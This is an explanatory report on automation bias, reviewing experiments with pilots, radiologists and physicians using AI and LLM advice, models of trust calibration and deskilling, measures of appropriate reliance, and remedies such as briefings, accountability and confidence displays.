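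When ice on the wings causes a stall, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power, but when the ice is on the tailplane, the nose drops by itself and the pilot has to pull back. The right response to one kind of stall can make the other worse, and the pilot has only seconds to decide which it is. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots in a simulator an aid for this decision. Pilots stalled in 30% of the icing encounters without an aid, 18% with accurate advice, and 89% with inaccurate advice.

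These figures give a rough idea of how good such an aid has to be. If it is right in a share *q* of encounters, the expected stall rate with the aid is

18*q* + 89(1 − *q*) = 89 − 71*q* per cent.

This is below the unaided 30% only when *q* is greater than 59/71, or about 83%. An aid that is right three times out of four would therefore cause more stalls than it prevented. This assumes that pilots would follow the aid just as closely whatever its record, but pilots who saw it fail a quarter of the time would presumably become more wary.

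Pilots who follow an icing aid may be acting reasonably, since they have little time and ambiguous evidence, and the aid may be more accurate than their own judgment. The students in the 1999 flight experiment had less reason to follow their aid, because the researchers had told them that the gauges were fully reliable and the aid was not. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they still followed it 65% of the time. Some of those who followed it may not have read the gauges. The others must have trusted the aid more than the instructions justified.

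Sarter and Schroeder also compared a status display, which showed pilots where the ice was, with a command display, which showed them what to do about it. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with the command display, perhaps because people who have to work out the action themselves are more likely to notice that something doesn't fit. But other experiments have provided only limited support for this difference. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) only partly reproduced it in another icing experiment, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, which mainly tested a display of the aid's confidence. In the Berlin experiments, an aid that only gave a diagnosis misled students about as often as one that also carried out the repair.

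If people follow machines because they think the machines' judgment is better than their own, experts should be harder to mislead. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the figures. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

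| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they scored only slightly better when the suggestions were right. This may be because they were more confident in their own skill or needed less effort to check a rating. Even so, they followed the system or made some other mistake in more than half the cases where it was wrong.

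In the emissions experiment, performance was also linked to general attitudes to AI, more strongly than to any demographic factor. Some of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those who liked AI let more errors through, while sceptics were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

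The researchers randomised the AI's early record, so that half the participants started with three correct suggestions and half with three wrong ones. This made no difference to how they treated the next seven. The result is still consistent with the belief explanation, because three errors in a row should lower people's opinion of the AI only if they notice them, and nobody told the participants which suggestions were wrong. In Berlin, where students discovered the early failure for themselves, it had a lasting effect.

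*Persuasiveness of Expert Systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) found that people judged the same advice to be more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer than when they thought it came from a human expert. But physicians sometimes fail to benefit from a machine that outperforms them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. If the physicians had thought GPT-4 was better than they were and simply followed it, their scores should have risen towards its own.

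### Feeling less responsible

The evidence for shared responsibility comes mostly from attempts to make people feel more accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of their glass-cockpit pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect on errors. The researchers then found that pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever their group, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

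That second result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers looked for it after the main test had failed, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without either causing the other. Still, the result raises the possibility that the instruction failed because it couldn't make professional pilots feel more responsible than they already did.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The researchers assigned the students at random, so accountability must have caused the improvement. But that doesn't mean a lack of responsibility caused the errors. Someone who has to justify a decision will put more work into it, so accountability should help even if people follow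 machines only to save effort. The experiment also linked omission errors to a decline in vigilance, and commission errors to failing to take account of other information and believing that the aid had superior judgement.

A better test is to change how many people share the task. If working with a machine makes a person feel less responsible, adding a second person should make them feel even less so. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automated aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong directions.

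Crews should have done worse if shared responsibility were the main cause, and better if a second person were a reliable safeguard. Both effects may have been present and cancelled out, but nobody has shown this. Of the three explanations, shared responsibility has the least direct support.

### Physicians who knew about the risk

Most of these experiments used aids that gave a short message, a mark or a number, but a language model can give a whole diagnosis and explain it in fluent prose. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial of how such advice affects physicians when it contains errors. The physicians worked in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

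*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, alongside their usual resources. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and left the recommendations unchanged for the other 22. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to read the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

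Physicians earned points for every part of their answer, according to the *Trust or Verify?* registration. For each patient, they named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, then chose one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with partly corrupted advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the chosen diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages appear to include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted 11.6-point difference in overall scores came entirely from the other three patients, on whom the group with corrupted advice must have averaged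 about 23 points lower.

That is a serious effect in physicians who had just spent 20 hours learning about the problem. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped. The researchers have since tested a different safeguard on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), which a later section covers along with other remedies.

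The trial can't show why the physicians went wrong, because they all worked under the same conditions and only the quality of the advice differed. A registry entry for it, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists diffusion of responsibility, overconfidence in technology and cognitive offloading, which are the three familiar explanations under other names. Any of these, or something simpler, could have produced the result.

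### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu suggested a simpler explanation, that physicians who receive wrong information make more mistakes whether it comes from a language model, a textbook or a colleague. In their view, the trial shows the effect of bad information, and calling that effect automation bias adds a claim about machines that the researchers did not test.

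They are right about the design, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and only the quality of the advice differed. A third group without advice would help answer a different question, whether the corrupted advice left physicians worse off than they would have been alone. Other studies have found that it can. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below its unaided level, and the icing experiment found the same effect in pilots. A wrong note from a senior colleague might lower accuracy just as much.

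The missing group is one that receives the same errors, word for word, under a human name. The full experiment would have four groups. Two would get ChatGPT's recommendations, sound for one and partly corrupted for the other, and two would get the identical texts labelled as the opinion of an experienced physician. If *D*<sub>AI</sub> is the drop in score that the errors cause under the AI label, and *D*<sub>human</sub> the drop under the human label, then the part of the effect that is specific to machines is

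*D*<sub>AI</sub> − *D*<sub>human</sub>.

Qazi and colleagues measured only *D*<sub>AI</sub>, which was about 14 points. The objection would be correct if *D*<sub>human</sub> were also 14, but if it were 4, most of the effect would depend on the source being a machine.

Such a trial would need four times as many physicians, 176 instead of 44, to estimate the difference between two differences as precisely as the original trial estimated a single difference. Detecting a machine-specific effect of 7 points as reliably as the original could detect a difference of 14 would require quadrupling the number again, to about 700. Fewer physicians would be needed if each saw both labels on different cases.

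In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues asked 265 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with the help of written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whether it was labelled as human or AI. The radiologists among them rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it.

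Radiologists who thought less of the AI's advice still did worse when it was wrong. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, and it counts against the idea that people follow machines mainly because they think machines are superior. Reading a plausible answer may be enough to influence people, because it gives them something to look for and they notice what fits. That would also explain why the pathologists abandoned a correct estimate, since they had already done the work and saved no effort by switching.

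But someone who stops looking once the machine has answered still shows automation bias, as the term is used here, even if a colleague's answer would have had the same effect. A physician who weighed all the findings and was persuaded by a bad argument made a mistake but did not show this bias. To show it in the physicians, Qazi and colleagues would have needed a record like the Berlin log of which findings each physician examined, and what else they looked up, before and after reading the recommendation.

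Evidence from short notes on an X-ray also doesn't settle the question for language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the underlying answer deserves, but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested whether this makes automation bias more likely. The four-group experiment could also test this if half of the physicians under each label received the same recommendation as a bare diagnosis.

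## How automation bias distorts trust and reliance

A physician who accepts a system's wrong recommendation without checking it usually doesn't find out right away that it was wrong. As far as she can tell, the system was right again and she has a little more reason to trust it. Automation bias therefore not only causes individual errors but also deprives people of the evidence they need to judge a system, so their trust can stop matching its reliability without their noticing.

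### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose, a scheme Lee had developed with Neville Moray. Performance is what the system does and has done so far. Process is how it works. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system because it has held the lane for a year, because she knows its camera follows the painted lines, or because the maker intends it for motorways and she is on one.

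These kinds of information lead to different expectations when conditions change. A driver who knows only the system's record has no reason to expect trouble on a road where the paint has worn away, but one who knows about the camera does. In research on trust between people, trust with several bases was fairly stable, while trust with only one was fragile. Lee and See think this may explain why trust in automation is only sometimes robust.

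People can have faith in a machine before they have seen much of its performance. Muir and Moray found this among operators who had read a description of what the automation was for. Researchers had expected trust in machines to develop as it often does between people, starting with a track record and ending in something like faith. Trust can also come from things that have no bearing on performance. In studies that Lee and See review, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and cool colours and a balanced layout had a similar effect for websites.

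### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See add two standards, because trust that matches a system's average performance can still mislead people in a particular case.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose image-reading software is right on 98% of clear scans and 62% of blurred ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A radiologist who expects it to be right 80% of the time on every scan has the average right, but she trusts it 18 points too little on the clear scans and 18 points too much on the blurred ones, where her own judgement is most needed.

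Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to how well it works. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes as the system's capability changes. The officers of the Royal Majesty lacked both. They trusted "the GPS" as a whole, although their receiver had a satellite mode and a much less accurate dead-reckoning mode, and their trust did not change when the cable came loose.

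When people see a fault in an automated system, they can limit their distrust to the part that failed. In experiments by Lee and Moray and by Muir and Moray, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

### How trust falls and returns

Lee and Moray studied how trust changes over time with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which operators could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Trust fell most just after a fault, but part of the effect came later, and recovery was gradual too. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can describe this pattern. A simple one is

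*dT*/*dt* = (*T*\* − *T*)/*τ*,

where *T* is the person's trust, *T*\* is the level it would eventually reach if the system went on performing as it does now, and *τ* is a time constant that sets how fast it gets there. Suppose a fault cuts trust from 90 to 60 on a 100-point scale, the system then works perfectly, and *τ* is 10 hours. Trust will be back to about 79 after 10 hours and 88.5 after 30.

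The time constant measures temporal specificity. If a system's reliability changes from hour to hour and the operator's trust takes ten hours to adjust, the trust will nearly always be out of date. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. That is a lot for a model of human behaviour, although the model describes people in a simplified plant.

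The equation predicts that trust will recover fully when the automation improves, but Lee and Moray found that it did not. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automatic controller working, and so had little chance to notice the improvement.

In these plant simulations, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can learn to allow for a constant error. When a fault is permanent, trust declines until operators understand the fault and find a way to work around it.

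Reliance also depends on how much people trust the automation relative to themselves. Lee and Moray's operators tended to use manual control when they were confident in themselves and distrusted the automation, and automatic control when the reverse was true. When a car navigation aid made errors, trust and reliance fell more among drivers in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers in the unfamiliar city had less knowledge of their own to use instead, so the same loss of trust would have changed their behaviour less.

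### Is the first failure special?

Researchers have proposed a first-failure effect, which could mean either that people are worst at catching the first failure they encounter or that this failure reduces their trust more than later ones do. The evidence for the two claims is different.

There is good evidence that people can miss an automated aid's first failure and catch the next. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students who had never seen the aid miss a fault overlooked the first one it missed, but far fewer overlooked the second. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens applies this to real equipment. A failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users may never happen to a typical user, so someone who does encounter it will probably have no experience of it. But a failure can make people more vigilant only if they notice it, which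 may be why early errors had no effect in the emissions experiment.

The evidence about lost trust is more mixed, since a good start seems to have made people less tolerant of failure in one study and more tolerant in another. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it once they found that it made mistakes. They also cite a driving study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which trust was more resilient when reliability began high and declined than when it began low and improved.

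People's prior expectations may explain the difference. A single error disproves a belief that the system is perfect, but someone who already expects one error in 20 learns very little from it. To test this, an experiment would have to vary what people hear about a system separately from how it performs.

### How automation bias sustains itself

All of this assumes that people notice the failures. In learned carelessness, people check less as their trust grows, and Lee and See point out that trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults. An example with invented numbers shows how large the resulting error can be.

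Someone receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and checks 40% of them. She finds 20 of the errors. She counts the 600 recommendations she didn't check as correct, so she infers an error rate of 20/1,000, or 2%, when the true rate is 5%. Reassured, she checks only 10% of the next 1,000. This time she finds 5 of the 50 errors and infers a rate of 0.5%. The true error rate is still 5%, but she now thinks it is a tenth of that, and she misses 45 errors instead of 30.

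If *e* is the true error rate and *c* is the share of outputs she checks, the rate she infers is

*e* × *c*.

The system looks more reliable to her when she checks it less. With the costs used earlier, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 0.4%. The true rate is more than 12 times that threshold, but she estimates it at 0.5%, which makes checking seem barely worthwhile.

She divides the errors by the wrong number. She should divide them by the number of checks, which gives 5% both times (20/400 and 5/100). Fewer checks make this estimate less precise, but it stays correct on average. Its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points with 400 checks and 2.2 with 100.

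The example assumes that she picks recommendations to check at random, that a check always reveals an error, and that the system's error rate stays the same. It also assumes that she checks less when the system seems better, and that the errors she misses never come to light in some other way. Changing the last assumption makes the biggest difference. If a share *s* of the missed errors surfaces anyway, for example through complaints, the inferred rate becomes

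*e* × [*c* + *s*(1 − *c*)].

With *s* at 30%, she infers 2.9% the first time and 1.85% the second. She still underestimates the error rate, but her estimate cannot fall below 1.5%, even if she stops checking altogether. The loop is therefore most dangerous in work where mistakes surface late or not at all. A driver learns within minutes that the satnav's route leads to a dead end, but a cancer missed on a mammogram may go unnoticed for years.

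There is some evidence that trust and checking are connected in this way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the evidence underlying an AI's advice reported less trust in the AI. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But this is a correlation, and people may also have lost trust because of what they found when they checked. Checking also did not decline over the four blocks of the Berlin experiments. Trust would drift upwards if people counted unchecked advice as correct, but it is unclear how often they do this or how quickly they stop checking.

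Distrust can also sustain itself, because someone who doesn't trust a system doesn't use it and so never sees it work. Lee and Moray found that this feedback can push people to fully automatic or fully manual control, and Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust may determine which. How easily a distrustful person can regain trust depends on the automation. A display that highlights possible targets remains visible to someone who ignores it, but someone who switches off an automatic pump controller can't see how well it works.

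### When the skill to check fades

A person who rarely does a task may also lose the skill needed to check the machine's work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. Automation takes away the regular practice that maintains an operator's skills, but the operator must still take over when the machine can't handle a situation, which is when the task is likely to be hardest.

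Some of the knowledge people lose is hard to write down. Lee and See quote an operator from Shoshana Zuboff's study of computerised plants who had once judged a boiler by its sounds and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable without those cues. This operator knew what was missing, but someone who learned the job from a screen would never have acquired the skill.

Fading skill worsens the underestimate in the earlier example. Suppose the person who checks 10% of the recommendations now recognises only 60% of the errors she looks at. She finds 3 errors instead of 5 and infers a rate of 0.3%, which is below the break-even rate of 0.4%, so she seems to have a good reason to stop checking. Dividing by the number of checks no longer corrects the estimate, because it gives 3/100, or 3%, when the true rate is 5%. She would need someone with better skills, or a set of cases with known answers,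 to discover how much she is missing.

A study of colonoscopy suggests that using AI can make experienced doctors worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

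This was an observational before-and-after comparison that did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients, the doctors' workload or something else may have changed at the same time. Three months is also a short time for people with years of practice to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when there were none. That would be just as bad for the patients, but a habit might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Repeated tests without AI, in doctors who had used it and doctors who had not, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

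Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and noted that researchers rarely measure loss of skill. Most experiments are too short to show it anyway.

Even people who keep their skills can lose track of what is going on. A pilot may still fly well by hand but need time to work out what the autopilot was doing before taking over. Wickens summarises a 2013 meta-analysis in which higher degrees of automation helped people more when the automation worked but left them worse off when it failed.

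### False alarms and misses

An aid that warns of danger can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real threat. Designers can usually make one of these errors less common, but the other more common, by changing how much evidence the aid needs before it gives a warning. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how an imperfect aid's bias toward one type of error affects people's trust in it and dependence on it, using a simulated task in which they keep drones from colliding.

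False alarms should give people a reason to ignore warnings, while misses should give them a reason to keep looking when the aid gives no warning. Lee and See describe a related distinction by Meyer, who called acting on a warning "compliance" and depending on a system's indication that all is well "reliance". This report uses "reliance" more broadly. Meyer found that people were more cautious with automation that called for compliance.

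Evidence supports both effects. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, students who saw the aid miss faults during training became more watchful only while it was silent.

People need to judge an aid's warnings and its silences separately. Suppose a drone operator has 10,000 encounters with other aircraft, 100 of which would end in a collision if nobody acted. A sensitive aid warns of 95% of the real threats but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the harmless encounters. A less sensitive aid warns of 80% of the real threats and gives a false alarm in 1% of the harmless encounters.

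| | Sensitive aid | Less sensitive aid |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 590 | 179 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 16% | 45% |
| Threats missed | 5 | 20 |
| Share of silences that hide a threat | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 98.8% |

An operator has good reason to trust the sensitive aid a great deal when it is silent, but much less when it gives a warning. An operator who trusts it equally in both cases will misjudge one or the other. The less sensitive aid is more accurate overall but misses four times as many threats, so an operator can't rely on overall accuracy to decide what to do when an aid gives a warning or stays silent.

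Warnings can be worth acting on even when few of them are real. If a detour always prevents the collision, it is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 16% of what a collision would. But an operator who has made five unnecessary detours in a row may not think the next one is worthwhile.

People's responses to an aid can also depend on what they hear about it and how its warnings sound. In one experiment by Bliss and colleagues, people no longer responded more slowly to an alarm if they had heard that it gave fewer false alarms than it really did. In another, people complied more with more urgent warnings, even when many were false. Neither effect made people better at telling which alarms were real, though both would look like improvements to someone counting responses.

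### Measuring appropriate reliance

Many studies of AI advice measure how often people agree with the AI or how often they switch to its answer. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a more informative pair of measures, which require participants to answer alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the full definitions.

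Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person's final answer is right when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person's final answer is still right when their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

Suppose someone's first answer is wrong in 30 cases where the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 24 of them. Her RAIR is 24/30, or 0.8. In another 10 cases she is right at first and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4. Her RSR is 4/10, or 0.4. She usually accepts correct advice, but she also follows wrong advice more often than she resists it.

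The switch rate doesn't show this. She switches in 24 + 6 = 30 of the 40 cases where she and the AI disagree, or 75%, but other people could switch equally often with very different results. To compare them, suppose the person and the AI agree from the start in another 60 cases. They are right in 55 of these and wrong in 5, and nobody changes those answers.

| | Switches to the AI's answer | Final agreement with the AI | RAIR | RSR | Correct out of 100 |
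|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the example | 30 of 40 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 83 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 30 of 40 | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 95 |
| Often switches at the wrong time | 30 of 40 | 90% | 0.67 | 0 | 75 |
| Always follows the AI | 40 of 40 | 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 85 |

The first three people have the same agreement and switch rates, but their scores differ by up to 20 points. Two-thirds of their agreement comes from cases where they and the AI gave the same answer independently. Raees and Papangelis make this point about agreement rates in general. They also criticise the traditional measure of overreliance, which counts every wrong answer that matches wrong AI advice, even if the person had already given that answer alone.

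The two ratios also show whether someone can tell good advice from bad. A person who switches at random with probability *p* will have, on average, an RAIR of *p* and an RSR of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. So

RAIR + RSR − 1

measures how much better than chance the person is at choosing when to switch. In the example it is 0.2, which means that she switches 80% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. For someone who always follows the AI it is 0. But she gets only 83 cases right, two fewer than if she had always followed the AI, because it is right in three-quarters of their disagreements. The ratios describe a person's judgement, and how much that judgement is worth depends on how common each kind of case is.

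Considering both ratios can change how we judge a design. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive, whether or not it was right.

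*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a single overall score. Adding explanations raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not depend measurably on whether the advice was right, so the higher score is not evidence that explanations helped people spot errors.

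Trust questionnaires are even less suited to measuring appropriate reliance. Wickens notes that trust and dependence are often only weakly correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between trust scores and following the AI's advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Even a perfect correlation would not be enough, because a questionnaire gives one score for the whole session, and appropriate reliance depends on what a person does in each case.

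Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake at first, although spotting a shared mistake is a valuable skill. The ratios also require people to answer before seeing the advice, as did 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. In ordinary work, people often see the machine's answer first and never form their own. Answering first may itself reduce automation bias, since the pilots who had begun their own route plans were less likely to accept the computer's poor one. Experiments that measure reliance this way may therefore find less automation bias than the same people would show at work.

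## What warnings, training and interface changes achieve

Warnings and training are meant to change what people expect of an automated system, accountability to give them a reason to try harder, and confidence displays to show them which outputs to examine. Any of these remedies for automation bias can reduce commission errors simply by making people reject more advice. A fair test therefore has to measure both commission errors and how often people reject correct advice, but few studies have done so.

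### Warnings and briefings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the system can be wrong. Skitka told the students this in her 1999 flight experiment, and they believed her. According to her report to NASA, *Automation*, the students with an aid estimated afterwards that it had caught about 81% of events, when it had caught 94%. Although they underrated the aid, they didn't watch the gauges closely enough and missed 41% of the events it didn't flag.

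Within that group, students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer errors (the correlation was −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors). But they gave their estimates after the session, and those who had caught wrong directives had reason to give higher estimates. Careful checking may therefore have led to the higher estimates, rather than the reverse.

A second experiment in the same report tested stronger instructions on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Their aid failed to flag six events and gave six wrong directives. Skitka told one group of crews that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and another that they must. A third group also had to check, and was told that people tend to over-rely on decision aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. The word "Verify" appeared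 on the screen with every directive for half of all the crews.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, plus a briefing on the bias | 2.59 |

Crews with the briefing made about a third fewer commission errors than crews with the ordinary instructions. The briefing had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6 across all crews. The "Verify" prompt had no effect on either kind of error.

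This may be because a wrong directive puts a message on the screen, which can remind a briefed student to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so the student has to remember to look. The "Verify" prompt was also a reminder, but it appeared with every directive, right or wrong. Students couldn't use it to decide which directives to check, so they could learn to ignore it.

It is less certain that knowing about the bias reduced errors. Skitka reported that the briefed crews did better than both other groups, but a rough calculation from her averages and standard deviations, with 32 crews in each group, clearly supports only one of those comparisons. The briefed crews made on average 1.25 fewer errors than those with ordinary instructions (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1), but only 0.72 fewer than those who had to check (about −0.2 to 1.7). Because the briefed crews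 also had to check, the second comparison isolates the effect of the briefing, and chance could explain that difference.

Briefed crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives, although Skitka had told them that the gauges were always right. She counted errors only when the aid failed, so she would have missed it if the briefed crews also ignored more of its correct directives.

A person can understand a warning and still not act on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an email that Tesla's then president wrote in 2016 after testing the company's Autopilot. He said he had missed his exits because he was busy with emails and calls, though he knew this was "not a recommended use". Weeks later, a driver died in the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot. Investigators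 found that he had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. One accident can't show how often such alerts work, but both drivers knew or had been told what they were supposed to do.

### Training with real failures

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since the briefing left most of the problem in place. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had completed a 20-hour AI course.

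But this training mostly told people about failures. The Berlin students who experienced missed faults in training became much better at catching them, though no better at catching wrong diagnoses. So training can help a lot, but probably only with the kinds of failure it includes.

Laplace's rule of succession suggests why experience might last longer than a warning, and also why it should wear off. In its general form, someone who has seen *k* errors in *n* outputs should estimate the chance of another as

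(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

In this simple model, with the costs used earlier, checking stops being worthwhile after about 250 correct outputs for someone who has never seen an error. For someone who saw two staged errors among ten training cases, it stays worthwhile for about 740 correct outputs after training, roughly three times as long. An operator who handles 50 outputs a day would still reach that limit in three weeks.

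The trainee also overestimates how often the system fails at first, because two errors in ten is far more than most real systems make. She may check too much or reject good advice until experience at work corrects her estimate. An employer could avoid some of this by telling trainees that the failures are staged and how rare real ones are. None of these experiments tested whether the training would still work if trainees knew this.

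### Accountability and a second person

Holding people accountable for their work acts on their motivation. In the accountability experiment, which tested 181 students, it helped those who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Students accountable for other parts of the task did no better than those who weren't held accountable at all. Accountability also didn't help the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested.

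Accountability may work by restoring the sense of responsibility that an automated aid takes away. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (correlation 0.66). But students who believed that the aid made them more accurate also did so (correlation 0.59). The questionnaire results therefore don't establish whether students followed the aid because they felt less responsible or because they thought it was good.

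A simpler explanation is motivation. Students taking part for course credit have little at stake, and telling them they will have to defend their accuracy shows them what to work on. Professional pilots already care about avoiding errors. This also explains why accountability for something other than accuracy didn't help. The failure of the cash bonus in the emissions experiment is only weak evidence against this explanation, because many of those participants seem not to have understood the rules.

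In Skitka's crew experiment, pairs of students did no better than students working alone. *Automation Bias and Errors*, the published version of the experiment, also reports this result. A second person should have helped even if neither person tried any harder. Students missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not flag. If two people each missed 31% and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, which would lower the average from 1.85 missed events to about 0.6.

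In each pair of students, the pilot steered while the co-pilot worked on 75 multiplication problems, which Skitka assigned to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both students therefore had the kind of work that draws attention away from gauges. People may also watch less carefully when someone else is watching. Skitka's report cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

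In a companion study at NASA, published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier and colleagues found that the errors persisted among 48 professional pilots. All of them flew in two-person crews, so the study shows that having a second pilot doesn't always prevent the bias. Without single pilots for comparison, it can't show whether a second pilot reduces it.

### Showing when the system is likely to be wrong

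A general warning lowers trust in every output, while a good confidence display lowers it only where the system is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the aid was right in 90 cases out of 100 and the person in 80. A general warning lowered the number of correct decisions from 90 to 85.

Now suppose a display flags 7 of the aid's 10 wrong answers and 9 of its 90 right ones. The person follows the aid in the other 84 cases and gets 81 right. In the 16 flagged cases she uses her own judgement and gets 80%, or about 13, right, for a total of about 94. This is better than always following the aid because the aid is right in only 9 of the 16 flagged cases, or 56%. If the aid had been right in 85% of the flagged cases, ignoring it there would have lowered her score, even though 85% is below its overall 90%.

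McGuirl and Sarter tested such a display in their 2006 icing experiment. One group of pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while another saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working. Unlike the overall figure, the updated estimate let pilots adjust to each encounter.

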